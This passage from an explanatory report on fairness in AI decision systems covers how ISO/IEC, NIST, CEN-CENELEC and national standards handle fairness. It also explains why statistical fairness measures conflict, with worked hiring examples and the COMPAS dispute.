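The workers avoided most of the gap that the tool would have created. But their decisions with the tool were close to their earlier ones, so they may simply have continued much as before. A smaller gap also doesn't prove that the decisions were better. By the tool's own measure, the workers were right for 50.4% of children and the tool for 48.4%, but the tool was ahead in an earlier version of the data. Stapleton and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about accuracy, partly because the decisions affect the outcomes used to judge them.

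Algorithms can sometimes reduce bias in people's decisions. In a field experiment on child protection, *Better Together?* (2025) found that giving workers an algorithm's risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. The evidence from courts is mixed. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews research in which some judges outperformed an algorithm's recommendations. In sentencing, however, race helped predict when judges departed from the advice, and Black defendants received longer sentences.

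Warning reviewers about an AI's possible bias may help them make fairer decisions. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 non-experts made parole decisions. Their decisions showed less sex and ethnic bias when the screen displayed the AI's possible ethnic bias than when they had no AI. The improvement over AI advice without the display was marginal. The researchers had also balanced the advice, so the experiment did not test whether a warning protects people from biased advice.

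### What a standard should ask organisations to assess

A standard cannot assume that human review removes a model's bias or adds to it. Schwartz and colleagues note that "system" can refer to the organisation and society around the software. Assessing this wider system is more useful than assessing the software alone, because the same model can have different effects in two organisations.

An employer would need to compare decisions by group in three situations: recruiters without the model, the model alone, and recruiters with the model. Testing only the tool would have overstated the gap in actual decisions in Allegheny County, and testing only participants' unaided choices would have missed the bias in Wilson and colleagues' experiment. The employer should also record when recruiters override the model and for which candidates, since a low overall rate could hide frequent overrides against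 one group. A police department should record the number of patrols in each district alongside the number of crimes, so that people can tell whether a high crime count reflects more crime or more patrols.

The assessment should also cover the organisation's own rules. In interviews after their experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A recruiter who notices a biased recommendation may still follow it if the employer seems to want that result.

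## Fairness as AI risk standards describe it

The main AI risk standards mostly offer a procedure for fairness instead of a definition. An organisation works out for itself what a fair result would be, writes this down and tests its system against it. ISO and IEC describe fairness but expressly decline to define it. NIST names some of the concerns that fairness includes and warns that perceptions of it differ. A recruiter who wants guidance on when to override a model will therefore not find a definition of a fair decision in these standards.

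### Two descriptions of fairness

ISO/IEC TR 24027 describes fairness as a treatment, behaviour or outcome that "respects established facts, beliefs and norms" and does not result from favouritism or unjust discrimination. It does not define the term, however, because of its "highly socially and ethically contextual nature". NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* covers fairness in section 3.7, "Fair – with Harmful Bias Managed".

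| | TR 24027 | NIST, section 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| What fairness involves | Respect for facts, beliefs and norms; no favouritism or unjust discrimination | "Concerns for equality and equity" |
| What it varies with | Culture, generation, geography, political opinion | Culture, application |
| How it relates to bias | A biased system can be fair and an unbiased one unfair | A system can be unfair even after developers reduce its harmful biases |
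| What an organisation should do | State its priorities and assumptions, then choose measures | Recognise and consider the differences |

ISO and IEC include generation and political opinion among the factors that affect what people consider fair. Even two recruiters who share an office may disagree, so a company can't determine what is fair by finding out what people in a particular country believe.

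The ISO/IEC description also shows why a definition would be hard to write. Suppose most people in a country believe that women should not drive lorries. A hiring model that rejects every woman who applies for a driving job respects an established belief. Under the description, the model is unfair only if the rejections are "unjust" discrimination, so readers must already know what is just to apply it.

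NIST similarly does not explain whether equality or equity should prevail when they conflict, though it mentions both in the same sentence. Equality usually means treating everyone the same, while equity means adjusting for people's different circumstances. An employer applies equality by giving every applicant 30 minutes for a written test, and equity by giving dyslexic applicants 40 minutes.

### Biased but fair, unbiased but unfair

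ISO and IEC use two cases to distinguish bias from fairness. In one, people with relevant qualifications make up a far larger share of a university's hires than of the population. This is a systematic difference in treatment, and so a bias, but ISO and IEC consider that the hiring policy can be fair as long as how the university determines relevant qualifications does not discriminate against particular demographic groups.

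That condition matters. If the university required an unbroken publication record, an auditor who checked only whether it applied this rule consistently would miss the disadvantage to people who took time off to raise children.

The other case is the policy of rejecting everyone, which is unbiased but unfair to qualified people. Knowing whether a system is biased is therefore not enough to show whether it is fair.

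NIST reaches a related conclusion: "Systems in which harmful biases are mitigated are not necessarily fair." Its example is a system whose predictions are roughly balanced across demographic groups but which people with disabilities or poor internet access cannot use. The example does not fit neatly with NIST's own categories, because an organisation that took systemic bias seriously would count inaccessibility as an unmitigated bias. NIST's statement is more useful as a warning against treating balanced predictions as proof of fairness.

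Some disagreements also have no technical solution. In another ISO/IEC example, a university uses an AI system to award scholarships to graduate students. An admissions officer wants the awards spread fairly across regions, while a professor wants an award to go to a deserving student with a particular research interest. If the system follows the professor's priorities, a deserving applicant from another region may miss out, and redesigning the system may not reconcile the two aims.

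ISO and IEC advise organisations to be open about such priorities so that they can choose the right statistical measures. If a university started by choosing a measure, such as equal award rates for all regions, it would overrule the professor without any discussion.

### A procedure in place of a definition

TS 12791, the ISO/IEC specification on treating unwanted bias, turns this advice into requirements. In the final draft, which their members voted on in the summer of 2024, ISO/IEC set out steps that include the following:

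1. Identify the people whom unwanted bias could foreseeably affect, including those who never use the system. If a company trains an online chess program on tournament games, for example, the players in those tournaments count as interested parties.
2. Document what the system needs to do to reduce unwanted bias. These requirements can come from the law, customers' expectations or the organisation's own ethics policy, among other sources.
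3. Document the intended operating conditions, which can include the geographical, linguistic, socioeconomic or cultural context. A company that runs a live system should be more precise about these than one that produces a general pre-trained model.
4. Set acceptance criteria before evaluating the system, and justify them in writing. Criteria for the system's outputs must be quantitative, such as a maximum false positive rate.
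5. Tell the relevant stakeholders if the system is less correct for some groups than for others, and explain the difference.
6. Declare which stakeholders took part in the decisions. They must then indicate whether they are satisfied with how the system operates.

ISO/IEC's October 2024 edition keeps the draft's clause headings for these steps and its definition of an "at-risk group", the stakeholders whom unwanted bias can harm. It describes the techniques as "agnostic of context", so the organisation has to supply the context.

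Suppose an employer decides in advance that its model may miss at most 20% of qualified applicants, then tests it on two groups:

| Group | Qualified applicants | Missed by the model | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 153 | 17% |
| B | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Total | 1,000 | 193 | 19.3% |

The model meets the criterion, but it would have failed if the employer had applied the same limit to each group separately. The draft does not specify which version to use. The employer must disclose the gap, explain it and treat the risk to group B, but ISO and IEC do not say how small the gap has to become. The employer may have had few records from group B, but that explanation would not by itself make a 40% error rate acceptable.

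Setting the limit in advance still has some value, because an employer that chose its limit after seeing the results could make any model pass. An auditor can check the dates to confirm that the limit came before the results. The employer could have chosen 40% from the start, but it would then have had to justify that figure in its documentation.

Another weakness is that the tolerances apply to "functional correctness", the degree to which a system gives correct results. The landlord's software that turns away families makes no mistakes by its own specification, so it could meet a very strict tolerance. The last step might expose the problem if the landlord included a tenants' association among the stakeholders and the association said it was dissatisfied. ISO and IEC require stakeholders to give their view, but the draft's acceptance clause does not state what should happen if that view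 is negative.

Under the "map" function of NIST's voluntary framework, an organisation similarly documents the laws, norms and expectations that apply where it will use the system. NIST says its list of actions is not a checklist.

CEN and CENELEC approved TS 12791 in October 2024 for provisional use in Europe, initially for three years. According to the European cover page of the ISO/IEC text, they ask their members after two years whether to convert it into a European Standard, and countries can keep conflicting national standards until that is decided. The specification is not a harmonised standard.

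### Risk criteria without risk levels

The European draft standard prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), also leaves the provider to set the acceptable level of risk. The draft, dated May, adapts methods from product safety to cover fundamental rights as well as health and safety. A provider identifies what could go wrong, estimates the probability and severity of each harm, and reduces the risks. It then judges whether the remaining risks are acceptable, individually and together. The draft requires objective criteria for this judgement but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

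This method works best for physical hazards. An engineer can estimate how often a toy's battery will overheat and how badly it might burn a child. Discrimination is harder to express as a probability and a severity. Suppose one model wrongly rejects half of a group that makes up 2% of applicants, and another wrongly rejects 1% of all applicants at random. Both wrongly reject 1% of applicants, but only the first concentrates the harm on one group. A provider that looked only at the overall probability would consider the two risks equal.

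An annex to the draft covers fundamental rights, including variation in how they are protected and criteria for judging interference with them. The annex is informative, meaning it offers guidance and contains no requirements.

The provider must also take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which CEN-CENELEC explain as what people currently accept as good practice in technology, not necessarily the latest research. This requirement could prevent a provider from setting very lenient criteria if the field had an agreed practice, but Davis and Schmidt consider the state of the art for bias far from settled.

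### National documents that go further

Some public authorities have made more of these choices themselves. In 2023 India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre, part of the Department of Telecommunications, published TEC 57050:2023, a standard for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems. An assessor judges the risk of bias, sets thresholds for statistical measures and tests the system against them. The standard thus treats fairness as measurable, although the thresholds depend on the case.

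Agarwal, Kumar and Nene (2025), in *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard*, propose extending the standard, which mainly covers data in tables, to images, text and generative AI. They also explain why a telecoms authority would be interested in fairness, warning that biased algorithms in future 6G networks could distribute access or capacity unequally by location, device type or equipment make. None of these is normally a protected characteristic, but owning a cheap phone or living in a remote village could easily be a proxy for poverty.

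In 2018, Singapore's central bank published the FEAT principles (fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency) for the use of AI in finance. Under these, a firm's decisions should not systematically disadvantage any individual or group unless the firm can justify them, and the firm must also be able to justify using personal attributes as inputs. Justifying a decision requires more than explaining it. A bank could explain a gap between groups by pointing to its old records, but it would need a better reason to justify the gap.

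The other is AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit that the government launched in 2022. It helps a company select and calculate fairness measures, but it does not set an ethical standard or guarantee that a system is free of bias. It is closer to TS 12791 than to FEAT in how it treats the question of what is fair.

China focuses on the content that chatbots and similar services produce. The main text is the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025; GB/T 45654-2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" means the standard is recommended, not mandatory. It is based on a technical document of February 2024, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated both texts.

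The 2024 document covers training data, models and providers' safety measures. Its categories of discriminatory content are ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation and health, plus a category for other kinds. Unlike the Chinese list, the list of grounds for discrimination in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes sexual orientation but not region or occupation.

The Chinese document also requires assessors to sample at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. This threshold covers all prohibited content together, including political content, so it does not limit the gap between groups. Of ISO/IEC's five kinds of unfair impact, the categories mainly address stereotyping and denigration, so a chatbot could avoid every insult on the list and still rank job applicants from one region too low.

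### Who may decide what is fair

Companies and courts could more easily apply a standard that specified what counts as fair, but many critics doubt that a standards committee has the right to decide this. Davis and Schmidt, who raised this problem of legitimacy when discussing the word "unwanted", also see advantages in leaving details to standards: legislators can keep the law general, more agile bodies can fill in the details, and companies can be more certain how to comply.

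For bias, however, Davis and Schmidt think a standard may be either too vague to offer real guidance or too prescriptive for the variety of AI systems and social values. In their view, TS 12791 avoids the questions of what bias is and how to correct it. European committees should have an easier task than ISO because they have EU fundamental rights to guide them and do not need worldwide agreement. But they would still have to turn those rights into technical steps, and probably write many documents to cover different uses.

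In *Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) describe three ways a standards body can handle moral questions. It can answer them itself, but this raises concerns about democracy because standardisation tends to exclude the public. It can follow whatever consensus already exists, which leaves developers and users to decide what fairness requires. Laux and colleagues prefer a third option, in which standards require a minimum of testing, documentation and public reporting so that people with the legitimacy to make such decisions locally have the information they need.

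This proposal is itself a procedure, and there is a good case that a general standard cannot offer much more. TS 12791 applies to organisations of every type and size, and to classification tasks in any field. If it limited the difference in error rates between groups to 5 percentage points, that limit might be far too lax for a cancer test and unattainable for software that recognises rare dialects. A single definition of fairness could also conflict with the law in some countries whose standards bodies belong to ISO.

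The case is weaker if outsiders never see the results. Under the draft of TS 12791, an organisation decides who the "relevant stakeholders" are and informs them, while Laux and colleagues want public reporting. Applicants from group B might never learn that the employer's model misses 40% of the qualified people in their group. A procedure also doesn't remove the moral choice. Somebody at the company decided to apply the 20% limit to all applicants together, and the company may well benefit from this more lenient version.

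A public authority can choose a definition of fairness for its own country, as Singapore partly did for finance with the FEAT principles. If the authority answers to an elected government, it has a better claim to decide than a committee of technical experts. But a company operating in several countries may then have to meet several definitions.

### The revision of the NIST framework

A government can order changes to the values in a standard. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). The notice above the framework describes the new version as "in progress", but no revised text had appeared by early December 2026, so section 3.7 still has its 2023 wording.

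In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a version of the AI Risk Management Framework aimed at operators of critical infrastructure. The framework's name may change. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* describes an executive order of 29 September that directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" but leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. A day later, NIST's topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had a new title but still listed the framework under its existing name.

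The instruction applies most directly to the framework's third "govern" category, where NIST calls on organisations to prioritise "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes" when they manage AI risks. This wording was still online in July 2026. The description of fairness in Section 3.7 contains the word "equity" once and does not mention diversity or inclusion, so NIST could rewrite the governance passage without changing that description.

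If NIST also deleted "equity" from section 3.7, leaving only "equality", an employer that gave dyslexic applicants extra time could no longer cite "equity" in support, although disability law might still require the extra time. The section's warning that balanced predictions may "exacerbate existing disparities" would also lose some of its basis, because the warning is about more than identical treatment.

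The instruction came from an elected administration, so it has a form of authority that standards committees lack. This also makes the wording less stable, because a later administration could tell NIST to put "equity" back.

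## Statistical measures of fairness and why they conflict

An employer that follows TS 12791 has to express its idea of fairness as numerical criteria for its model. Most of the proposed measures require a rate from the confusion matrix to be the same in every group. When the groups have different base rates, a model that satisfies one measure will usually fail another, even though each measure sounds reasonable.

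### Five measures and one hiring model

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job. Fifty applicants in group A and 20 in group B are qualified. The employer's model has a true positive rate (TPR) of 80% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 20% in both groups.

| Group | Qualified people selected | Unqualified people selected | Total selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 50 |
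| B | 16 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 32 |

The next table applies five common measures to this model. TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, and PPV is the positive predictive value.

| Measure | What must be equal in both groups | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rate | (TP + FP) ÷ all applicants | 50% | 32% |
| Equal opportunity | TPR | TP ÷ all qualified | 80% | 80% |
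| Predictive equality | FPR | FP ÷ all unqualified | 20% | 20% |
| Equalized odds | TPR and FPR | Both of the above | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% |
| Predictive parity | PPV | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 80% | 50% |

The model satisfies three of the measures and fails two. Applicants from group B could complain that it selects fewer of them, and the interviewers could complain that half of the people it selects from group B can't do the job. ISO/IEC TR 24027 has a separate heading for each of the first four measures but none for predictive parity, although that measure was central to the best-known dispute about fair algorithms.

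Each measure reflects a different moral idea. Under demographic parity, groups should share jobs in proportion to their numbers. This measure does not use labels, such as records of who is qualified, so it appeals to people who distrust those records or who think past injustice explains the difference in base rates. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) describes it as well suited to employment and university admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime.

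*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raises two objections to demographic parity. An employer could satisfy it by choosing qualified people from group A and unqualified people from group B. Demographic parity would also forbid a perfect model, which in the example would select 50 people from A and 20 from B.

Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. It requires nothing for people who would default. Predictive equality requires that innocent people in both groups face the same risk of a false accusation, so it matters most when a positive result is a punishment. Equalized odds combines the two requirements, so that people with the same true outcome have the same chance of a positive result, whatever their group.

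Predictive parity (easily confused with predictive equality) requires shortlisted candidates to be equally likely to be qualified, whichever group they belong to. Here, those from group B are less likely to be qualified, so a recruiter who noticed would have a reason to be more suspicious of all of them, including the qualified ones. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) makes a similar argument about cases where the same score corresponds to different probabilities in different groups.

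### Where the conflict comes from

The conflict is a matter of counting. Take a group of N people with base rate p:

1. The group contains p × N qualified people, and the model selects TPR × p × N of them.
2. For every qualified person it selects, it also selects (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV unqualified people. At a PPV of 80%, this is one unqualified person for every four qualified ones.
3. The number of false positives is therefore TPR × p × N × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV.
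4. Dividing this by the number of unqualified people, (1 − p) × N, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR, only the first term, the ratio of qualified to unqualified people, can differ. It is 1 for group A (50 ÷ 50) and 0.25 for group B (20 ÷ 80), so B's false positive rate must be a quarter of A's. If the employer raises B's PPV to 80% and keeps its TPR at 80%, the model selects 16 qualified and 4 unqualified people from B. B's false positive rate falls to 5% (4 ÷ 80), while A's stays at 20%.

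Chouldechova used this equation to show that predictive parity and equal error rates are incompatible when base rates differ. An employer can equalise any two of the three rates and accept a gap in the third:

| Equal in both groups | Remaining rate | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV 80%, TPR 80% | FPR | 20% | 5% |
| PPV 80%, FPR 5% | TPR | 20% | 80% |
| TPR 80%, FPR 20% | PPV | 80% | 50% |

Some of these options are better than others. Under the option in the middle row, the employer would turn away 40 of the 50 qualified people in group A. For tools that predict crime, Chouldechova thinks it may be best in at least some cases to let the predictive values differ.

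Demographic parity creates a further conflict. If the employer selects 50 people from each group, at least 30 of those from B must be unqualified, because B has only 20 qualified applicants. B's false positive rate is then at least 37.5% and its PPV at most 40%.

Demographic parity also conflicts with equalized odds. A group's selection rate is TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p), so if both groups have the same TPR and FPR, their selection rates differ by

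(TPR − FPR) × difference in base rates = 0.6 × 0.3 = 18 percentage points

If a model has the same true positive rate and false positive rate for two groups with different base rates, it selects the same share of each group only when those two rates are equal. The model would then select qualified and unqualified people equally often, which is no better than choosing at random.

### The result for scores

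Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores, before anyone chooses a cutoff. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 0.7, for instance, 70% really are qualified.
- Balance for the positive class: qualified people have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: unqualified people have the same average score in both groups.

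The hiring example shows why these conditions conflict. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, which is 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B. Let q be the average score of qualified people and u that of unqualified people. If q and u are the same in both groups, then

0.5q + 0.5u = 0.5

0.2q + 0.8u = 0.2

The only solution is q = 1 and u = 0, so the model would have to give every qualified person a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0.

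Perfect prediction is therefore one exception to the result. The other is equal base rates, which would make the two equations identical. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that there are no others, whatever method produces the scores, so a committee that rates applicants by hand faces the same limits as software.

Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy all three conditions but do not guarantee it. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) describes two invented groups with the same average risk, one of which has more people at very high risk. A single cutoff selects more people from that group and gives it a higher false positive rate.

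For yes-or-no decisions, the exception for perfect prediction also covers some imperfect models. A model that never selects an unqualified person has an FPR of 0% and a PPV of 100% in both groups. It can satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity even if it misses some qualified people, as long as it misses the same share in each group.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) traces the conflict between statistical measures of fairness to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers proposed several definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests and found that they could not all hold at once.

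### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the following two years. It counted scores of 5 or more as "higher risk". ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts behind these figures:

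| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Higher-risk score but no new arrest (FPR) | 45% | 23% |
| Low-risk score but a new arrest (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest among those with a higher-risk score (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because, among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have a higher-risk score. Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity, meaning that defendants with higher-risk scores were arrested again at similar rates in both groups (63% for Black defendants and 59% for White defendants). An earlier Northpointe study had also found similar accuracy by race. Given one person who reoffended and one who did not,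 COMPAS ranked the reoffender as higher risk 69% of the time for White defendants and 67% for Black defendants.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica's two-year dataset included too many people who had reoffended. This mistake made the base rates and predictive values in the table too high, but it did not affect the error rates and does not explain the disagreement.

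The two sides' findings are compatible. Using the table's base rates, the term p/(1 − p) in Chouldechova's equation is about 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for White defendants, so COMPAS could not have had both equal predictive values and equal error rates for the two groups. To have the same PPV and false positive rate for Black defendants as for White defendants, the tool would have had to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended, instead of 28%.

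The equation implies that COMPAS had to fail one of the two measures, but it does not establish which one should fail or that COMPAS was fair. Chouldechova also found that criminal history did not fully explain the difference in false positives. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants. After she adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

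Another weakness of Northpointe's defence is that a biased official can deliberately produce calibrated scores. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine a place where 20% of both Black and White defendants reoffend and the court detains anyone whose risk score is above 30%. An official carefully sorts Black defendants into scores of 10%, 20% and 40%, but gives every White defendant a score of 20%. The scores are correct on average for both groups, yet the court detains only Black defendants.

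### Comparing individuals instead of groups

All these measures compare averages, so a model can satisfy any of them and still treat two similar people very differently. Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness in 2012 to prevent this. Their rule is that similar people should receive similar predictions. For a yes-or-no decision, it becomes

difference between two people's chances of selection ≤ distance between them

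The distance measures how much the two people differ in ways that matter for the task. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of an interview can differ by at most 10 percentage points. A strict cutoff can break this rule. If the cutoff is 60 points, an applicant with 60 is certain to get an interview and one with 59 has no chance, even though they are almost identical.

The main objection is that a suitable distance is hard to find, as Hardt and colleagues point out. Someone has to decide, for example, whether an applicant who spent five years caring for children is close to one who worked throughout. That decision requires most of the moral judgement that the definition was supposed to help with.

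*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) notes two more limits. The definition requires nothing for people who are far apart, and two systems that each satisfy it may violate it when combined. Suppose two applicants are 0.1 apart and go through two rounds of selection. One has a 90% chance of passing each round and the other 80%. Each round is fair by the definition, but their overall chances are 81% and 64%, a difference of 17 points.

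Counterfactual fairness takes a different approach, asking what would have happened to the same person in another group. Kusner and colleagues introduced it, and it builds on Judea Pearl's framework for reasoning about cause and effect, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains. For a person about whom the employer knows certain facts, it requires

probability of selection if the person belonged to A = probability of selection if the person belonged to B

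This comparison has to change more than an applicant's recorded sex. A female applicant might never have taken a career break if she had been a man, so the break has to change too. A model that ignores sex but penalises career breaks would therefore fail, although it would pass a test that only swapped "female" for "male".

The main objection to counterfactual fairness is that it requires knowing what group membership causes, which the data may not settle. Hardt and colleagues proved that different causal explanations can produce exactly the same statistics on groups, predictions and outcomes. Because those explanations may call for different judgements about fairness, two experts could agree on all the statistics and still disagree about whether the model is counterfactually fair.

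### Getting close enough

An employer may accept small gaps instead of requiring exact equality. In 2023 Bell and colleagues found that, in practice, a model can satisfy several measures at once if small violations are allowed, especially if the model is accurate. However, Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can come close to meeting all their conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. These findings are compatible because how close a model can get depends on its accuracy and the base rates.

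Smola and Smola show how to calculate part of this limit. Add the gap in selection rates to the larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR. The total must be at least

(TPR − FPR) × difference in base rates

In the hiring example, the minimum is 18 points. The employer's model is exactly at that minimum, with all 18 points in the selection rates. If the base rates were 50% and 45%, the minimum would be 3 points, which many employers would probably accept.

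The gap between groups' predictive values also shrinks as their base rates get closer. If COMPAS's error rates for Black defendants had matched those for White defendants, the predictive values in ProPublica's dataset would have been about 70% and 59%, respectively. That 11-point gap is much smaller than the 30-point gap in the hiring example, where the base rates are further apart.

Better predictions help too. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derived an equation for scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole. It adds up the gaps in calibration and balance, weighted by how many people they affect and how well both groups are represented among them:

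total of weighted gaps = mean squared error × (B's share of the qualified − B's share of the unqualified)

The mean squared error is the average squared difference between a person's score and the true outcome, which is 0 or 1. In the hiring example, group B makes up 29% of qualified applicants and 62% of unqualified ones. The employer can't change these percentages, but it can reduce the error, and halving the error halves the total.

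Elzayn and Goldin used the COMPAS data to test several methods for making models fairer. Methods that reduced one gap tended to increase another, and the total grew because the models became less accurate. But a small total doesn't prove that a model is fair, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. The link to the mean squared error also holds only for yes-or-no outcomes. Elzayn and Goldin derived a more general equation for models that predict a quantity, such as income. Among these models, a more accurate one can have a larger total. In special cases, one of these models can satisfy both calibration and balance even though the groups differ and its predictions are imperfect.

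### Doubting the base rates

The conflict depends on a difference in base rates, and that difference may come partly from faulty records. Chouldechova acknowledges this problem with the COMPAS data, which record arrests rather than crimes. According to the FBI figures she cites, police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the measured base rates will differ even if the true ones are the same.

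If the groups' true base rates were equal, the mathematical obstacle would disappear, but the existing measurements would be unreliable. Suppose group B really has 50 qualified applicants, but the employer recorded only 20 of them as qualified. The model selects 16 of those 20. If it selects the other 30 at the same rate as everyone else labelled "unqualified", it selects 6 of them. The true positive rate in B is then 22 out of 50, or 44%, rather than the 80% calculated from the records. The model therefore misses more than half of B's qualified applicants, even though it appears to satisfy equalized odds.

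Of the five measures, only demographic parity avoids this problem, because it does not use the labels. An employer that suspects its labels are distorted therefore has some reason to prefer it, but needs outside evidence to measure the distortion. Adjusting the data is not enough. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data to equalise the base rates. The usual measures then suggested parity, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%.

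### Counting the cost of each error

Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest making decisions by weighing costs and benefits. For bail, they compare the benefit of preventing a violent crime with the cost of detaining someone. If detaining one person costs a fifth as much as a violent crime, a court should detain everyone whose risk of committing such a crime is above 20%. Applying the same threshold to everyone is a kind of equality.

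"Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness" estimated what would be lost by requiring other kinds of equality, using data on 3,377 defendants from Broward County and a new risk model. Each rule was set to detain 30% of defendants. The table compares three fairness requirements with a single risk threshold for everyone.

| Requirement | Share of detained people who are low risk | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
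|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Predictive equality | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 10% | 4% |

"Low risk" here means the court would have released the person under the single threshold. But under that threshold, the court would have detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of White defendants. Among defendants who did not later commit a violent crime, the rates were 32% and 14%, respectively.

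Unlike a comparison of rates alone, this method shows the trade-offs of each choice. But somebody still has to decide how much a wrongful detention matters compared with a crime. Corbett-Davies and colleagues assume that detention is equally harmful for every defendant, and they leave out long-term effects, such as the damage to a community where many people are in jail. Their estimates also rely on arrests, so any bias in policing affects both the risk scores and the estimated trade-off between fairness and public safety.

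### Testing more measures

An employer cannot avoid choosing among fairness measures by testing its model against a long list of them. Smola and Smola prove that if two groups' data differ, a model that passes every comparison on a finite list will still fail some other comparison, even when base rates are equal. For example, a model could select men and women at the same rate overall but reject far more women than men among applicants over 55.

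The theorem is stricter than most people's idea of fairness because it counts any statistical difference between the groups, even one that harms nobody. A longer list can still be useful. In Smola and Smola's test on the COMPAS data, the difference left after two comparisons was too small to measure. However, they chose those comparisons mathematically for this purpose instead of using the familiar measures.

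The result is a good reason to distrust certificates of fairness. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* warns that a company could tell a judge it had mathematically proved its algorithm fair. Such a proof would cover only the definition of fairness the company had chosen.

### Equality that makes people worse off

A company can also close a gap by treating the better-off group worse. The employer in the example could achieve demographic parity by selecting 32 people from group A instead of 50, which would not benefit anyone in group B.

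In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell call this "levelling down" and argue that many current fairness measures lead to it. A measure based only on the gap between groups gives the same result whether the employer improves outcomes for B or worsens them for A. They call this tendency "strict egalitarianism by default" and argue that it defeats the field's purpose of improving outcomes for disadvantaged groups.

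The objection is weaker when the number of places is fixed. If the employer has 82 interview slots and gives 41 to each group, the nine that A loses go to B. The objection is much stronger in medicine. If a hospital makes a cancer test miss more cases in men to match its performance in women, some men may die and no woman is better off.

Smola and Smola's experiments on COMPAS and two income datasets, with ten random splits of each, suggest that the problem is common. In all 30 cases, the best rule with exactly equal error rates was as informative for the harder-to-predict group as any cutoff on the same scores. The requirement therefore reduced accuracy only for the easier-to-predict group.

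Hardt and colleagues offer a partial defence of equalized odds. Under this standard, an employer can't benefit from accurate predictions for the majority until its predictions for the minority are equally good, so it has a reason to collect better data about the minority. This incentive works only if the organisation itself is harmed by the errors. An employer loses good workers when its model wrongly rejects them, but when a hospital's test misses a tumour, the patient suffers most of the harm.

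Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell found that researchers usually do not measure and report the evidence needed to justify levelling down, and they propose a framework based on harms instead. An organisation can at least publish each group's rates before and after a correction. If a correction changes two groups' true positive rates from 80% and 60% to 60% for both, a report that gives only the gap between them will make the correction look like a complete success.

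## Discrimination in different legal traditions

A company that publishes each group's rates may still not know whether a gap between them is illegal. Courts apply statutes and constitutions, and rarely start from a statistical measure. These laws differ on whether the company's intent matters, what can justify a gap, and whether a company may treat groups differently to repair past inequality.

This section uses as its example the hiring model that selects 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 32 of 100 from group B, so group B's selection rate is 0.64 times group A's. In this example, group A is men and group B is women, because the United States, the European Union, South Africa, Canada, India and China all restrict sex discrimination in hiring. The employer did not give the model data on applicants' sex and did not intend to disadvantage women.

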